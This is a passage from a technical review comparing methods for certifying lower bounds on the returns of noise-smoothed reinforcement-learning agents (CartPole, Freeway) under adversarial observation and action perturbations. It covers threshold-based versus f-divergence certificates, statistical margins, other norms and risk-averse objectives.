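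The calculation for the standard agent agrees with this. With an error probability of 1% shared among 200 thresholds, the limits are 0.941 and 0.784, and the certificate is 146.9. The improvement comes almost entirely from the higher probability. The band is narrower than the shared Clopper–Pearson limits for true probabilities between about 0.23 and 0.77. With the band, the certifier can also place thresholds at the sampled returns, whereas the shared limits need thresholds fixed in advance.

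The choice matters most for very reliable agents, because G is steep near a probability of 1. Suppose all 10,000 episodes score the full 200 points and r = 1. The band implies only that the true probability of a perfect score is at least 0.984. Since G(0.984) is 0.872, the certificate is about 87% of the maximum. Shared Clopper–Pearson limits raise it to 98%. A certifier who had decided in advance to use only the threshold at 200 could assign the whole 1% error probability to it and obtain a certificate of 99% of the maximum.

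After a sample of 10,000 perfect episodes, no valid method that uses only the returns and r can certify more than G(0.99954) with 99% confidence. An agent that scores 200 with probability 0.99954 and otherwise 0 has a slightly more than 1% chance of producing such a sample, so the certificate must also hold for that agent, including in the one-step game where an attack achieves G(0.99954).

The table gives the certificates after 10,000 perfect CartPole episodes, at 99% confidence.

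| Attack ratio r | Band | Clopper–Pearson, 200 thresholds | Highest valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 189.9 | 199.0 | 199.5 |
| 1 | 174.5 | 196.4 | 197.9 |
| 2 | 110.9 | 172.6 | 181.1 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 107.4 | 124.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way of training agents for higher certificates, notes that certified returns drop rapidly to zero as the budget grows. Some of that drop comes from the limited number of episodes. At r = 5, playing 100,000 perfect episodes instead of 10,000 would raise the highest valid certificate from 9 to about 28.

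### Tuning on one sample and certifying on another

The direct method requires choosing ν and η and estimating the average of f*(η + ε_D − J/ν). Mu and colleagues choose ν and η using a first sample of 1,000 episodes, then estimate the average using 10,000 new ones.

The new episodes are necessary because the best ν and η for a sample partly fit its random variation, so the bound would be too high on average if it were evaluated on the same sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which supplies the margin, applies to a function chosen before the episodes are played.

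Write h(J) for f*(η + ε_D − J/ν), and let R be the difference between its highest and lowest values over all returns from a to b. With M new episodes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − α:

E_p[h(J)] ≤ (1/M) Σᵢ h(Jᵢ) + R√(ln(2/α) / 2M)

The certificate is ν times the difference between η and the right-hand side. Both versions of the paper by Mu and colleagues print the probability statement with the inequality reversed, giving the chance of a small error as *at most* 1 − α instead of at least 1 − α. Their procedure uses the correct inequality.

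For 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence, the square root is 0.0163, which is also the half-width of the band. For the hockey-stick divergence, the margin in points of return is λ(θ − a) times this number. With λ = 1.57 and θ = 200, the margin is 5.1 points, which lowers the standard agent's bound from 148.45 to 143.3.

Mu and colleagues also tune λ "to achieve the best certificate". For Hoeffding's inequality to apply, λ must be chosen using the first sample as well. A certifier who tried 100 values on the final sample and kept the best result would have to divide α by 100, which widens the margin from 0.0163 to 0.0223.

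A further weakness of the published algorithm is that its first stage ignores the margin that the second stage will add, which can make the certificate worthless. For the agent with approximately normal returns, a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 12, the Kullback–Leibler certificate at r = 0.5 equals the threshold-based one, 144.0, when the distribution is known, and the best ν is 24. At that ν, the worst-case weight of an episode with a return of 0 is about 457. Such episodes practically never occur, but the certifier can't rule them out, so R has to include them. The margin is then 24 × 457 × 0.0163, or about 179 points, which is more than the 144.0 it is subtracted from. Choosing ν to account for the margin gives a value near 75 and a certificate of about 132. The band gives about 137 from the same episodes.

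### Hoeffding's margin and the band are the same correction

It is no accident that the band comes out ahead. The following argument is a deduction from the inequalities above, not a published theorem.

Write ψ(J) for νf*((θ − J)/ν), the quantity whose average the direct method estimates. Since ψ never increases as the return rises, we can write ψ(J) as ψ(b) plus everything that ψ loses between J and b. If w(x) is the rate at which ψ falls at x, its average over the sample is

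ψ(b) + ∫ₐᵇ w(x) [1 − Ŝ(x)] dx

The range of ψ is the integral of w. Hoeffding's margin is c times that range, and adding it gives

ψ(b) + ∫ₐᵇ w(x) [1 − (Ŝ(x) − c)] dx

So Hoeffding's margin has the same effect as lowering every threshold probability by c, as the band does. Both methods certify the same hypothetical agent, whose threshold probabilities are Ŝ(x) − c. When an agent's probabilities are known, no optimisation-based certificate exceeds the threshold-based one. The direct method with Hoeffding's margin therefore never gives a higher certificate than the band on the same episodes, whatever the choice of f, ν, η and λ.

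The band holds at all thresholds simultaneously, so the margin c is valid for every ν, η and λ simultaneously. A certifier who justifies c by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality can therefore tune all three on the same 10,000 episodes and leave out the first 1,000.

The direct method can do better with a different margin. Empirical Bernstein inequalities replace most of the dependence on the range with the variance measured in the sample. In the usual form, the margin is

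√(2V ln(2/α) / M) + 7R ln(2/α) / (3(M − 1))

where V is the sample variance. (The reference that Mu and colleagues give for Hoeffding's bound is, as it happens, a paper called *Empirical Bernstein Boosting*.) This margin needs a function fixed in advance, so the fresh episodes become necessary again.

The next table applies each margin at r = 0.5 and 99% confidence, assuming the 10,000 sampled episodes match the true distribution. The all-or-nothing agent scores 200 with probability 0.875 and 0 otherwise. The hockey-stick rows use λ = 1.57.

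| Method | Standard agent | All-or-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, exact probabilities | 150.8 | 148.5 |
| Thresholds, band | 145.4 | 143.4 |
| Thresholds, Clopper–Pearson shared 200 ways | 146.9 | 144.3 |
| Hockey-stick, Hoeffding | 143.3 | 143.3 |
| Hockey-stick, empirical Bernstein | 145.3 | 144.7 |

For the all-or-nothing agent, the direct method with the variance-sensitive margin gives a lower bound 0.4 points higher than the shared Clopper–Pearson limits do, because it estimates one average instead of 200 probabilities. A certifier who knew that the only possible returns were 0 and 200 could use a single threshold and get a bound of 146.0.

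The difference from the band is much larger for a perfect sample at r = 1. The direct method with an empirical Bernstein margin and λ of about 12.5 gives 195.7, compared with 174.5 from the band and 196.4 from Clopper–Pearson. So sampling error can reverse the order of the two methods, but only if the direct method has the more refined margin, whereas the published method uses Hoeffding's.

### The lowest sampled return is not a floor

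As with total variation, the hockey-stick constraint θ ≤ ν + (lowest possible return) must hold for every possible episode, not only the sampled ones. Mu and colleagues write this constraint using J(τ), the return of an episode τ, and a programmer could easily misread that notation.

Suppose again that every sampled CartPole episode scores 200. If the program takes 200 as the floor, it can set θ to 200 and ν close to zero, so the attack penalty νε_D vanishes. With λ = 1 and Hoeffding's margin calculated from the full range, the program then reports a certificate of 196.7 for an attack of any size, although the highest valid certificate at r = 5 is 9.2.

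The error from a false floor is small for weak attacks and grows with the attack budget. Suppose an agent scores 200 in 80% of sampled episodes and 100 in the rest. At r = 0.5, a floor of 100 gives a bound of 163.4 before any margin. If the agent also scored 0 in one episode in 2,200, which a sample of 10,000 would miss about 1% of the time, its threshold-based certificate would still be 163.1. At r = 5, the program with the false floor would still give a bound of at least 100, but an attack in the one-step game could push the agent's average return below 5.

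The two-stage design does not automatically catch the mistake. A new episode in the second stage may have a lower return than any in the first, and may break the constraint. If it does, the conjugate f* is infinite for that episode and the correct bound is minus infinity, but a program that evaluates only the finite part of the formula, λ max(y, 0), returns an ordinary-looking number.

The same error can occur with the range R in Hoeffding's margin. For the agent with normal returns, the lowest of 10,000 sampled returns might be about 105, but this does not prove that lower returns are impossible. Computing R from the sample would reduce the margin at ν = 24 from 179 points to about 2, and the program would report 141.8.

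Using the known floor a in both places fixes the problem. A higher floor is valid if it follows from the rules of the environment.

The threshold method avoids the problem because the band never assigns a probability of 1 to the lowest sampled return. Wang and colleagues place a threshold at every sampled return and start their sum at 0, so the first term is the lowest sampled return multiplied by G(1 − c). If that return is 100 and r = 1, the term contributes 87.2 points with 10,000 episodes at 99% confidence. Starting at 0 is valid as long as returns cannot be negative.

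### The published experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested CartPole, Freeway, one-point Pong and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They changed Mountain Car so that the return is 1 if the car arrives within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. Mountain Car and one-point Pong therefore each need only one probability.

Further CartPole experiments used noise levels of 0.6 and 0.8, and an agent that sees only the latest observation instead of the latest five. At large budgets, the single-observation agent's certificates exceeded the measured performance of its undefended version under attack, as the main agent's did. The undefended five-observation agent was much easier to attack than the undefended single-observation agent, probably because its network has 20 inputs instead of four.

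The attack on the smoothed agents averaged the network's estimates over 128 noise draws and searched for perturbations that changed the action with the best average. The attack may have been weak partly because the agent acts on a single draw, so such a perturbation may not change the action it takes.

Mu and colleagues compared their direct method with the threshold method on CartPole and Freeway in their main paper, with further results in an appendix. They report 99% confidence for both methods.

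| Task | Noise σ | Budgets plotted | Largest attack ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.2 | 0 to 1.0 | 5 |
| CartPole | 0.4 | 0 to 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Freeway | 0.03 | 0 to 0.4 | 13.3 |
| Freeway | 0.05 | 0 to 0.4 | 8 |

The published comparison presents its results as curves and gives no numerical gains. According to the paper, the direct method gives a tighter bound as the budget increases, "especially for the 'Freeway' environment". The two bounds move closer together as σ increases. The Freeway graphs also include the Lipschitz-based bound of Wu and colleagues, which the paper describes as too weak to compete with either method.

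The large attack ratios leave little room for a real gain. After 10,000 episodes, the highest valid certificate falls to 1% of the maximum return at r = 5.6. On Freeway, this happens at a budget of 0.17 for σ = 0.03 and 0.28 for σ = 0.05. At larger budgets, any valid curve must be close to zero, whichever method produced it. On CartPole with σ = 0.2, the limit is 125 points at a budget of 0.6 and 9 points at 1.0. Readers can check any published curve against these limits, which assume a floor of 0 and no knowledge beyond the returns and r.

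Mu and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows because returns vary more when the noise is stronger, which makes the sample average less accurate. The greater variance could affect the choice of ν and η from 1,000 episodes, but it cannot widen the margin in the second stage, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the range of h, not its variance. A simpler reason is that a larger σ lowers the attack ratio r. At a budget of 0.2, r is 1 for σ = 0.2 but 0.5 for σ = 0.4, and any two valid bounds that equal the clean average at r = 0 must approach each other as r falls.

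### Most of the computing time goes into playing episodes

On CartPole, Mu and colleagues report 0.016 seconds per budget for the direct method and 0.039 seconds for the threshold method. On Freeway, both take about 0.03 seconds.

These times cover only the final calculation. Kumar and colleagues report that a CartPole episode takes 0.13 to 0.20 seconds on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, depending on the noise level, and a Freeway episode about 1.35 seconds. Playing 10,000 episodes therefore takes 22 to 33 minutes for CartPole and almost four hours for Freeway. Training the agents took about 16 minutes for CartPole and 14 hours for Freeway.

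The same episodes can be used for every budget at a given σ. On CartPole, the direct method saves 0.023 seconds of calculation per budget, or just over one second for a graph with 50 budgets. But its first stage needs 1,000 additional episodes, which take at least 130 seconds. If the two groups' computers were comparable, the direct method would save time overall only for graphs with more than 5,000 budgets. On Freeway, it saves no calculation time, and the additional episodes take more than 20 minutes.

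The difference of 0.023 seconds probably reflects the code more than the mathematics. For CartPole, the threshold method needs one evaluation of G for each of 200 thresholds. The direct method with a hockey-stick divergence does not need a general convex solver either. For a fixed λ, the slope of its objective in θ is

1 − ε_D − λP(J < θ)

The best θ is therefore the return that a fraction (1 − ε_D)/λ of the episodes fall below, or the ceiling b if that fraction is 1 or more. Once the returns are sorted, a program can look this value up directly.

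Some users want the largest budget at which the certificate stays above a target, instead of a certificate for each budget. Since the bound falls steadily as the budget grows, Kumar and colleagues find this budget by binary search. Finding it to within 0.001 on a range from 0 to 1 requires about ten evaluations, which together take less than half a second with either method.

### What could explain the reported gains

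When the direct method uses Hoeffding's margin, the known floor and the correct divergence limit, its lower bound cannot exceed the band's on the same episodes. If the baseline used the band with a threshold at every sampled return, the reported gains must have another source. Several explanations are possible, and the published text does not give enough detail to choose between them.

The baseline may have used coarse thresholds, which can leave its lower bound far below the direct method's. Shared Clopper–Pearson limits could also slightly disadvantage the baseline where the threshold probabilities are close to one half.

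A floor set at the lowest sampled score would fit the reported pattern better. If a Freeway agent's lowest sampled score were 2, the direct method's bound would never fall below about 2, however large the budget, while the threshold-based bound would fall to zero. Stronger noise makes bad episodes more likely, so the lowest sampled score would drop and the two curves would move closer together.

The main formula of Mu and colleagues uses ε for both the budget and the divergence limit, and confusing the two would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent always scores 3 on Freeway, and the budget is 0.2 with σ = 0.03. For λ = 1 the correct limit is 0.999, so the direct bound is practically zero. A program that used 0.2 as the limit would give a bound of 2.4. As σ increased, this false bound would stay the same while the baseline rose, so the gap would narrow.

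On CartPole, this mistake would make almost no difference at σ = 0.4 and small budgets, because the budget and the correct limit are nearly equal there. For example, the correct limit for a budget of 0.2 is 0.197. At σ = 0.2, the correct limit for the same budget is 0.383, so the mistake would raise the bound considerably.

These calculations show which errors would be large enough to matter, but they are not evidence that the program contains any. Mu and colleagues have published their code, with scripts for generating certificates and a notebook for plotting the results. The README lists the commands but does not specify the floor, the range R, the values of λ tried or the thresholds used for the baseline.

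Anyone repeating the experiment should check the noise level, because the README has the note "std. dev 0.2" beside a CartPole training command with a noise setting of 0.1. This may be a harmless difference in units. But if the agent's noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the certificate used 0.2, the calculated attack ratio would be half the true one. For the standard agent at a true r of 1, the threshold-based calculation would then give 150.75 instead of 117.8. Such an error would raise the certificates of both methods, so by itself it would not explain a gain of one over the other.

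Later work uses one method or the other but does not compare the two. Wang and colleagues use the band and the threshold sum because, they say, this gives a tight bound, and they compare ways of training the agent. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* builds on the direct method and compares agents trained with different degrees of risk aversion.

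Anyone who has saved the returns from the original experiments could make a fair comparison with little computation. Both calculations would use the same 10,000 returns, the environment's known floor and the same confidence level, with a threshold at every sampled return. If the direct method with Hoeffding's margin still gave a higher bound than the band at any budget, one of the two programs would contain an error.

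## Attacks measured in other norms, and attacks on actions

Mu and colleagues also argue that direct optimisation covers attacks that earlier methods cannot. They write that the methods of Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues "can only handle observation perturbations under the l2 norm bound". They use f-divergences to certify against attacks with l1 budgets on observations and l0 budgets on actions.

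This fairly describes what Kumar and colleagues proved, since their theorem assumes normal noise and an l2 budget. But the threshold method requires only a curve that gives the lowest attacked probability for each clean probability, and any such curve can replace G.

### Budgets in the l1 norm

For l1 budgets, Mu and colleagues keep the Gaussian noise and use the total variation certificate. For the standard agent (returns of 200, 100 or 0 with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05) and r = 0.5, this certificate is 135.5. Their graphs of l1 certificates do not include the threshold method. They report that a larger σ makes the policy more robust until the noise reduces the agent's reward too much.

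The threshold-based certificate applies to this attacker unchanged. The l2 norm of a vector is never larger than its l1 norm, so an attacker with an l1 budget of B also stays within an l2 budget of B. The bound of 150.75 for the standard agent therefore still holds. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* uses the same inequality in its proof of the total variation limit.

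With normal noise, no method that uses only the returns and r can do better. The attack that reaches 150.75 in the one-step game changes a single number, so it has the same size in both norms.

Using total variation for l1 budgets can also give a lower certificate against a weaker attacker. For an l2 budget with r = 0.5, the hockey-stick certificate with the best λ is 148.45. The certificate for an l1 budget of the same size is 13 points lower, because total variation fixes λ at 1. An attacker with the l1 budget has fewer options, so the l2 certificate also holds against it. Mu and colleagues could therefore have improved their l1 certificates by reusing their l2 ones.

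### Noise designed for l1 attacks

A different noise distribution could give a higher bound against l1 attacks. For image classifiers, researchers have mainly tried Laplace and uniform noise. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), uniform noise certified 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 1, compared with 39% for an earlier method with Laplace noise. On ImageNet at a radius of 4, the figures were 25% and 14%. According to *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (2021), the 2020 paper also argued theoretically that uniform noise is optimal for l1 attacks among noises that are added to the input. The 2021 paper obtained better certificates with non-additive noise.

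*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reported 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3 with Laplace noise. The method passes the noise through a local linear approximation of the network, so it needs access to the network's internals.

The curve for uniform noise comes from Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. If the noise on each entry is uniform between −γ and γ, an event with clean probability s has an attacked probability of at least

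s − B/(2γ)

In the worst case, the attacker shifts one entry by B. The attacked range of that entry then misses a fraction B/(2γ) at one end of the clean range, and the event loses the probability in that part.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|x|/b). An attack of l1 size B can change the density of an episode record by a factor of at most exp(B/b), so the event's attacked probability is at least the larger of

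1 − exp(B/b)(1 − s) and exp(−B/b)s

The proof by Kumar and colleagues covers neither kind of noise, but both curves still hold against adaptive attackers. This follows from short deductions, not from published theorems about reinforcement learning.

For Laplace noise, the density ratio of an episode is a product over its steps. However the attacker chooses the perturbation εₜ, the factor for step t lies between exp(−‖εₜ‖₁/b) and exp(‖εₜ‖₁/b), where ‖εₜ‖₁ is the perturbation's l1 norm. The whole product therefore lies between exp(−B/b) and exp(B/b).

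For uniform noise, we can run a clean and an attacked episode side by side and draw their noisy readings so that, at each step, the two differ with probability at most ‖εₜ‖₁/(2γ). As long as all readings have matched, both episodes have the same history and the attacker cannot tell them apart. The probability that the readings ever differ is therefore at most B/(2γ), so the attack can lower the probability of any event by at most that amount.

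The table compares the guaranteed probabilities for an l1 attack with r = 0.5 when all three noises have the same standard deviation σ, so b = σ/√2 and γ = σ√3.

| Clean probability s | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.846 |
| 0.95 | 0.874 | 0.899 | 0.806 |
| 0.80 | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.656 |
| 0.50 | 0.309 | 0.247 | 0.356 |

Laplace noise gives the best bound for events that are nearly certain, and uniform noise gives the best bound for events with moderate probabilities. For the standard agent, the threshold-based certificates are 150.8 with normal noise, 149.3 with Laplace noise and 146.1 with uniform noise. At r = 2, uniform noise gives 59.5 and normal noise only 48.5. An agent that scores 200 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest would get a certificate at r = 1 of 191.8 with Laplace noise and 181.5 with normal noise. These comparisons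 assume that the agent earns the same clean returns with each type of noise, which would have to be tested.

The total variation certificate suits uniform noise. Its curve is s minus the total variation limit, cut off at zero, which is the same as the worst-case curve above. With uniform noise, the direct method and the threshold method therefore give the same bound when the distribution of returns is known. With normal noise, using total variation discards most of what is known about the attack.

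### Norms with p above 2

The lp norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. For p between 1 and 2, the l2 size of an attack is still no larger than its lp size, so the l2 certificate applies unchanged. For p above 2, this is no longer true. Among all perturbations with an lp size of B, the largest l2 size is

B × (dT)^(1/2 − 1/p)

where d is the number of entries in each observation and T is the number of steps. The attacker reaches it by spreading the perturbation evenly over all dT entries.

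CartPole has d = 4 and T = 200, so for p = 4 the factor is 800^(1/4), or about 5.3. An attacker with an l4 budget of 0.1 can add 0.0188 to every number the agent observes in the episode. This attack has an l2 size of 0.53, so with σ = 0.2 the attack ratio is 2.66. Putting the whole budget into one entry gives a ratio of 0.5.

Suppose an agent's action at each step is the sum of its four noisy readings, and the return is 200 if the sum of all 200 actions stays below a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the agent succeeds with probability 0.95 when there is no attack. Adding 0.1 to one reading lowers this probability to 0.948, while spreading the same l4 budget evenly over all the readings lowers it to 0.155. A certifier who assumed that the worst attack uses its whole budget on the first reading would therefore be wrong to certify a success probability of 0.874.

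*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* derives divergence limits only for l1 and l2 budgets and tests only these two norms, although it claims to cover every finite p ≥ 1. Its dual formula works for any p, given a valid divergence limit.

For p above 2, assuming that the attacker perturbs only the initial state can make the certificate too high. Under that assumption, the attacker could spread an l4 budget of 0.1 over only four entries, so the l2 norm of the perturbation could be at most √2 times the budget. The threshold-based certificate for the standard agent would then be 137.9, but the valid certificate for the whole episode is 19.0. For l1 and l2 budgets, the theorem on adaptive attacks makes the assumption harmless. Li and colleagues could support their claim for larger p by replacing B with B(dT)^(1/2 − 1/p) in the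 l2 limits.

The certificates would often be too low to be useful. For the version of Freeway with about 1.8 million inputs per episode, the factor is about 36 for p = 4 and 1,300 for the l∞ norm. Hayes developed a way to certify image classifiers in any lp norm and reported the same problem, that the radius smoothing can certify vanishes as p increases because the number of inputs is large. Neither the direct method nor the threshold method avoids this problem.

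### Random action replacement

An attacker may also interfere with the agent's actions instead of its observations, with an l0 budget of k changed actions per episode.

Mu and colleagues defend against such attacks by randomising the agent's actions. At each step, the agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − e and another action with probability e. In the experiment, the other action is the one the network estimates to be worst, while the theorem assumes that e is spread evenly over all the other actions. The two rules are the same in CartPole, which has only two actions. With three or more, e must be spread over all the other actions, because if the agent only ever took its best or worst action, an attacker could make it take a third one that never occurs in clean episodes, and the divergence used in the theorem would be infinite.

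That divergence is the Rényi divergence of order β,

D_β(q‖p) = ln E_p[(q/p)^β] / (β − 1)

For β > 1, limiting the Rényi divergence of order β is equivalent to limiting the f-divergence with f(x) = x^β − 1. As β approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Let e = 0.2, and suppose the attacker changes the preferred action at one step before the random replacement. The original action then has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the other action a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2. The ratio q/p is 1/4 for the first and 4 for the second, so

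E_p[(q/p)^β] = 0.8 × (1/4)^β + 0.2 × 4^β

For β = 2 this is 3.25. Each further change multiplies the average by the same number, whenever it occurs, so k changes give a limit of 3.25^k. The Rényi divergence is convenient for episodes because its limit for k changes is k times its limit for one, and the attacker cannot raise this limit by adapting.

The conjugate of f is 1 + (β − 1)(max(y, 0)/β)^(β/(β − 1)). Putting it into the dual gives a certificate of 94.6 for the standard agent with one change and β = 2.

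In the CartPole experiment, the attacker changed an action only when the network's estimated values for the best and worst actions were far enough apart. Mu and colleagues trained and tested the agent with random replacement, tuned β to maximise the certificate, and solved the nonlinear problem numerically. They report that a higher replacement probability made the policy more robust. They describe this as the first certification against l0 attacks on actions. They did not test a threshold-based alternative.

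### The exact curve for changed actions

The threshold method can handle these attacks too. Lee and colleagues derived exact worst-case curves for image classifiers that randomly replace pixel values by applying the Neyman–Pearson construction to groups of outcomes with the same density ratio. They note that the method works for any fixed-length sequence of symbols from a finite set. The 200 pushes in a CartPole episode are such a sequence.

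With two actions, one change and e = 0.2, there are only two groups. The original action has clean probability 0.8 and attacked probability 0.2, and the other action has the reverse. The worst event fills up the first group before it takes anything from the second. If its clean probability is s, its attacked probability is

C(s) = s/4 for s ≤ 0.8
C(s) = 1 − 4(1 − s) for s ≥ 0.8

An adaptive attacker can choose which step to change but cannot get below this curve, because the ratio q/p for the episode is always between 1/4 and 4. No event can therefore become less than a quarter as likely, and no failure can become more than four times as likely. (Applying the curve to adaptive attacks and to returns is again a deduction.)

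Several changes can be modelled with k biased coins that show "replace" with probability 0.2 without an attack and 0.8 with one. At each step the attacker chooses to change, the next coin determines whether the original action is replaced. Someone who knows only how the coins fell can therefore simulate the whole episode, and the exact curve for k changes is the curve for k independent coins.

| Clean probability s | One changed action | Two changed actions |
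|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.840 |
| 0.95 | 0.800 | 0.350 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

For the standard agent, the threshold-based certificate with one change is 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 100. With 10,000 episodes and the 99% confidence band, it falls to 93.1. The next table compares exact certificates for a known distribution of returns.

| Method | One changed action | Two changed actions |
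|---|---|---|
| Rényi, β = 2 | 94.6 | 29.3 |
| Rényi, best β | 100.0 | about 41 |
| Thresholds with the exact curve | 100.0 | 55.0 |

With one change, the Rényi certificate approaches 100 as β grows, because a divergence bound of infinite order limits q/p to 4. The exact curve depends only on this limit at probabilities of 0.8 and above. With two changes, a record can become up to 16 times as likely, but only if both coins show "replace", which happens in 4% of clean episodes. A limit on one Rényi divergence describes this only roughly.

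The certificate also depends on the number of possible actions. With three actions and the same e, each replacement has a clean probability of 0.1, so an attacker can make one of them eight times as likely. The standard agent's certificate for one change then falls from 100 to 70.

These figures assume that the attacker acts before the random replacement. If the attacker instead overwrites the final command without seeing the outcome of the replacement, one change can make the wrong push certain. In CartPole, the standard agent's certificate would then be 75. An attacker who also sees the outcome could do more damage, so a certificate for a real controller must specify where in the system the attacker interferes.

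Lee and colleagues also show that a curve designed for discrete noise can certify more than one designed for normal noise. A certifier could code the two pushes as 0 and 1, add normal noise with σ = 0.594 and round to the nearer value, which gives the same replacement probability of 0.2. The curve G is valid for this scheme, with r = 1.68, but certifies only 68.5 for the standard agent, because it allows for agents that use the exact noisy number, which rounding removes. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues certified an average of 3.46 changed pixels with the discrete curve and 1.80 with the normal one, for the same network.

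Even an exact curve can understate the robustness of a particular network. Lee and colleagues tried every possible change of up to two pixels and found that their digit classifier kept 92.6% accuracy, whereas the certificate guaranteed only 77.4%. For one pixel, the figures were 95.4% and 92.1%.

### When a divergence is easier to bound

For image classifiers, *Position* (2025) states that certificates based on exact worst-case behaviour have performed better than those based on differential privacy or Rényi divergence. The comparisons above suggest the same for returns. Divergences are more useful when the exact curve is hard to find.

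Consider an attacker who can either perturb the observations with a total attack ratio of 1 or change one action, and who can choose between them during the episode. Suppose that, after a few steps, the agent's probability of a perfect score is either 0.95 or 0.80, with equal chances. In the first case, perturbing the observations can lower it to 0.741, while changing an action can lower it only to 0.80. In the second case, changing an action does more damage and can lower the probability to 0.20. An attacker who waits before choosing could therefore lower the overall probability from 0.875 to 0.471. The separate curves give 0.560 for observations and 0.500 for actions, so even the lower of the two is too high to certify against this attacker.

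The Rényi divergence gives a valid bound with almost no extra work. At order 2, the divergence is at most r² = 1 for the observation attack and ln 3.25 = 1.18 for the action change. The larger limit holds whichever attack the adversary chooses and whenever it chooses, so the certificate of 94.6 for the standard agent remains valid. We could still work out the exact curve in this small example. If the attacker could divide a shared budget between many perturbations and several action changes, we would have to consider every possible division to calculate the curve exactly, whereas we could add the Rényi limits together.

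Related work on classifiers uses divergences for similar reasons. Xie and colleagues add noise to a model's parameters instead of its inputs, and derive a closed-form certificate from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a variant of the Rényi divergence to compare smoothing methods across several norms, without fixing the type of noise in advance. In reinforcement learning, someone certifying against a mixed attack or with a new kind of noise could start with a divergence bound, then switch to a threshold-based one if someone derives a curve that holds against adaptive attackers.

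## Certifying a risk-averse objective

The certificates compared so far all bound the expected return, but as *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) points out, two policies with the same expected return can differ greatly in risk. A CartPole agent that always scores 175 has the same expected return as the all-or-nothing agent, which drops the pole immediately in one episode in eight. Someone who cares about those failures needs a certificate for a quantity other than expected return.

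### Giving bad episodes more weight

One such quantity is the exponential utility,

U(β) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)], with β below 0

With β = −0.01, exp(βJ) is 0.135 for a return of 200, 0.368 for 100 and 1 for 0, so each loss of 100 points multiplies an episode's weight by 2.72. Taking the logarithm of the average weight and dividing by β converts it back into points. This gives the constant return that would be worth as much as the agent's uncertain one.

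For the standard agent (200, 100 or 0 with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05), the average weight is 0.2135, so U is 154.4, compared with an average return of 175. The agent that always scores 175 has a U of 175, and the agent that fails in one of every eight episodes has a U of 141.3. U approaches the average return as β approaches 0, and falls towards the lowest possible return as β becomes more negative.

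For β close to 0, U is approximately

E[J] + (β/2) Var[J]

The standard agent's returns have a variance of 2,875, so this approximation gives 160.6, about six points too high. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) gives the full series. The next term is β²κ₃/6, where κ₃, the third cumulant, measures how lopsided the distribution is. For the standard agent that term is −5.3, which accounts for most of the error. Rare disasters make κ₃ negative, so the variance alone understates how much they lower the risk-averse objective.

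Jonnalagadda and colleagues suggest choosing β by multiplying the absolute value of the average return by a number between −1 and 1 and dividing by the variance. They suggest then checking how much the third and fourth cumulants contribute. For the standard agent, β = −0.01 corresponds to a multiplier of −0.16.

On CliffWalking, a grid where the shortest route runs along a cliff edge, the agent trained with β = −0.01 kept farthest from the edge. It took 17.0 steps on average, compared with 15.5 for the risk-neutral agent.

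### The direct method applied to exp(βJ)

In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang extended the direct method to this objective in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Because β is negative, an attacker lowers U by raising the average of exp(βJ). Li and colleagues therefore put −exp(βJ) in the place where Mu and colleagues had J, and minimise its average over all distributions within the divergence limit. The dual becomes

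v = max over ν > 0 and η of ν[η − E_p f*(η + ε_D + exp(βJ)/ν)]

The term +exp(βJ)/ν replaces −J/ν inside f*, and the rest of f* is unchanged. The divergence limit ε_D also stays the same, because it depends on how far an attack can move the distribution of episodes, not on the quantity the certifier averages.

The answer v is a negative number with no obvious meaning in points. Since v is at most −E_q[exp(βJ)] for every allowed attack, −v is at least as large as the attacked average weight. Taking the logarithm preserves that order and dividing by the negative β reverses it, so

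(1/β) ln(−v)

is a lower bound on U under attack, in units of return. With the chi-squared divergence and r = 0.5, for example, the standard agent's average weight can rise from 0.2135 to at most 0.3192. The certificate is then −100 × ln(0.3192), or 114.2.

The printed algorithm stops at v and leaves the conversion to the reader. Its reward loop also wrongly applies the exponential after every step, instead of adding up all the rewards and applying it once. With β = −0.4 and a reward of 0.005 per step, the printed loop gives about 0.742 for both a 20-step and a 200-step episode, whereas the correct values are 0.961 and 0.670. A program that followed the loop literally would give almost the same value to good and bad episodes, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up.

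### Training at one risk level and certifying at another

The experiments set β separately for training and certification. The training value determines how risk-averse the agent is, and the certification value determines which objective the certificate covers. An agent trained to avoid risk can therefore receive a certificate for its ordinary average return.

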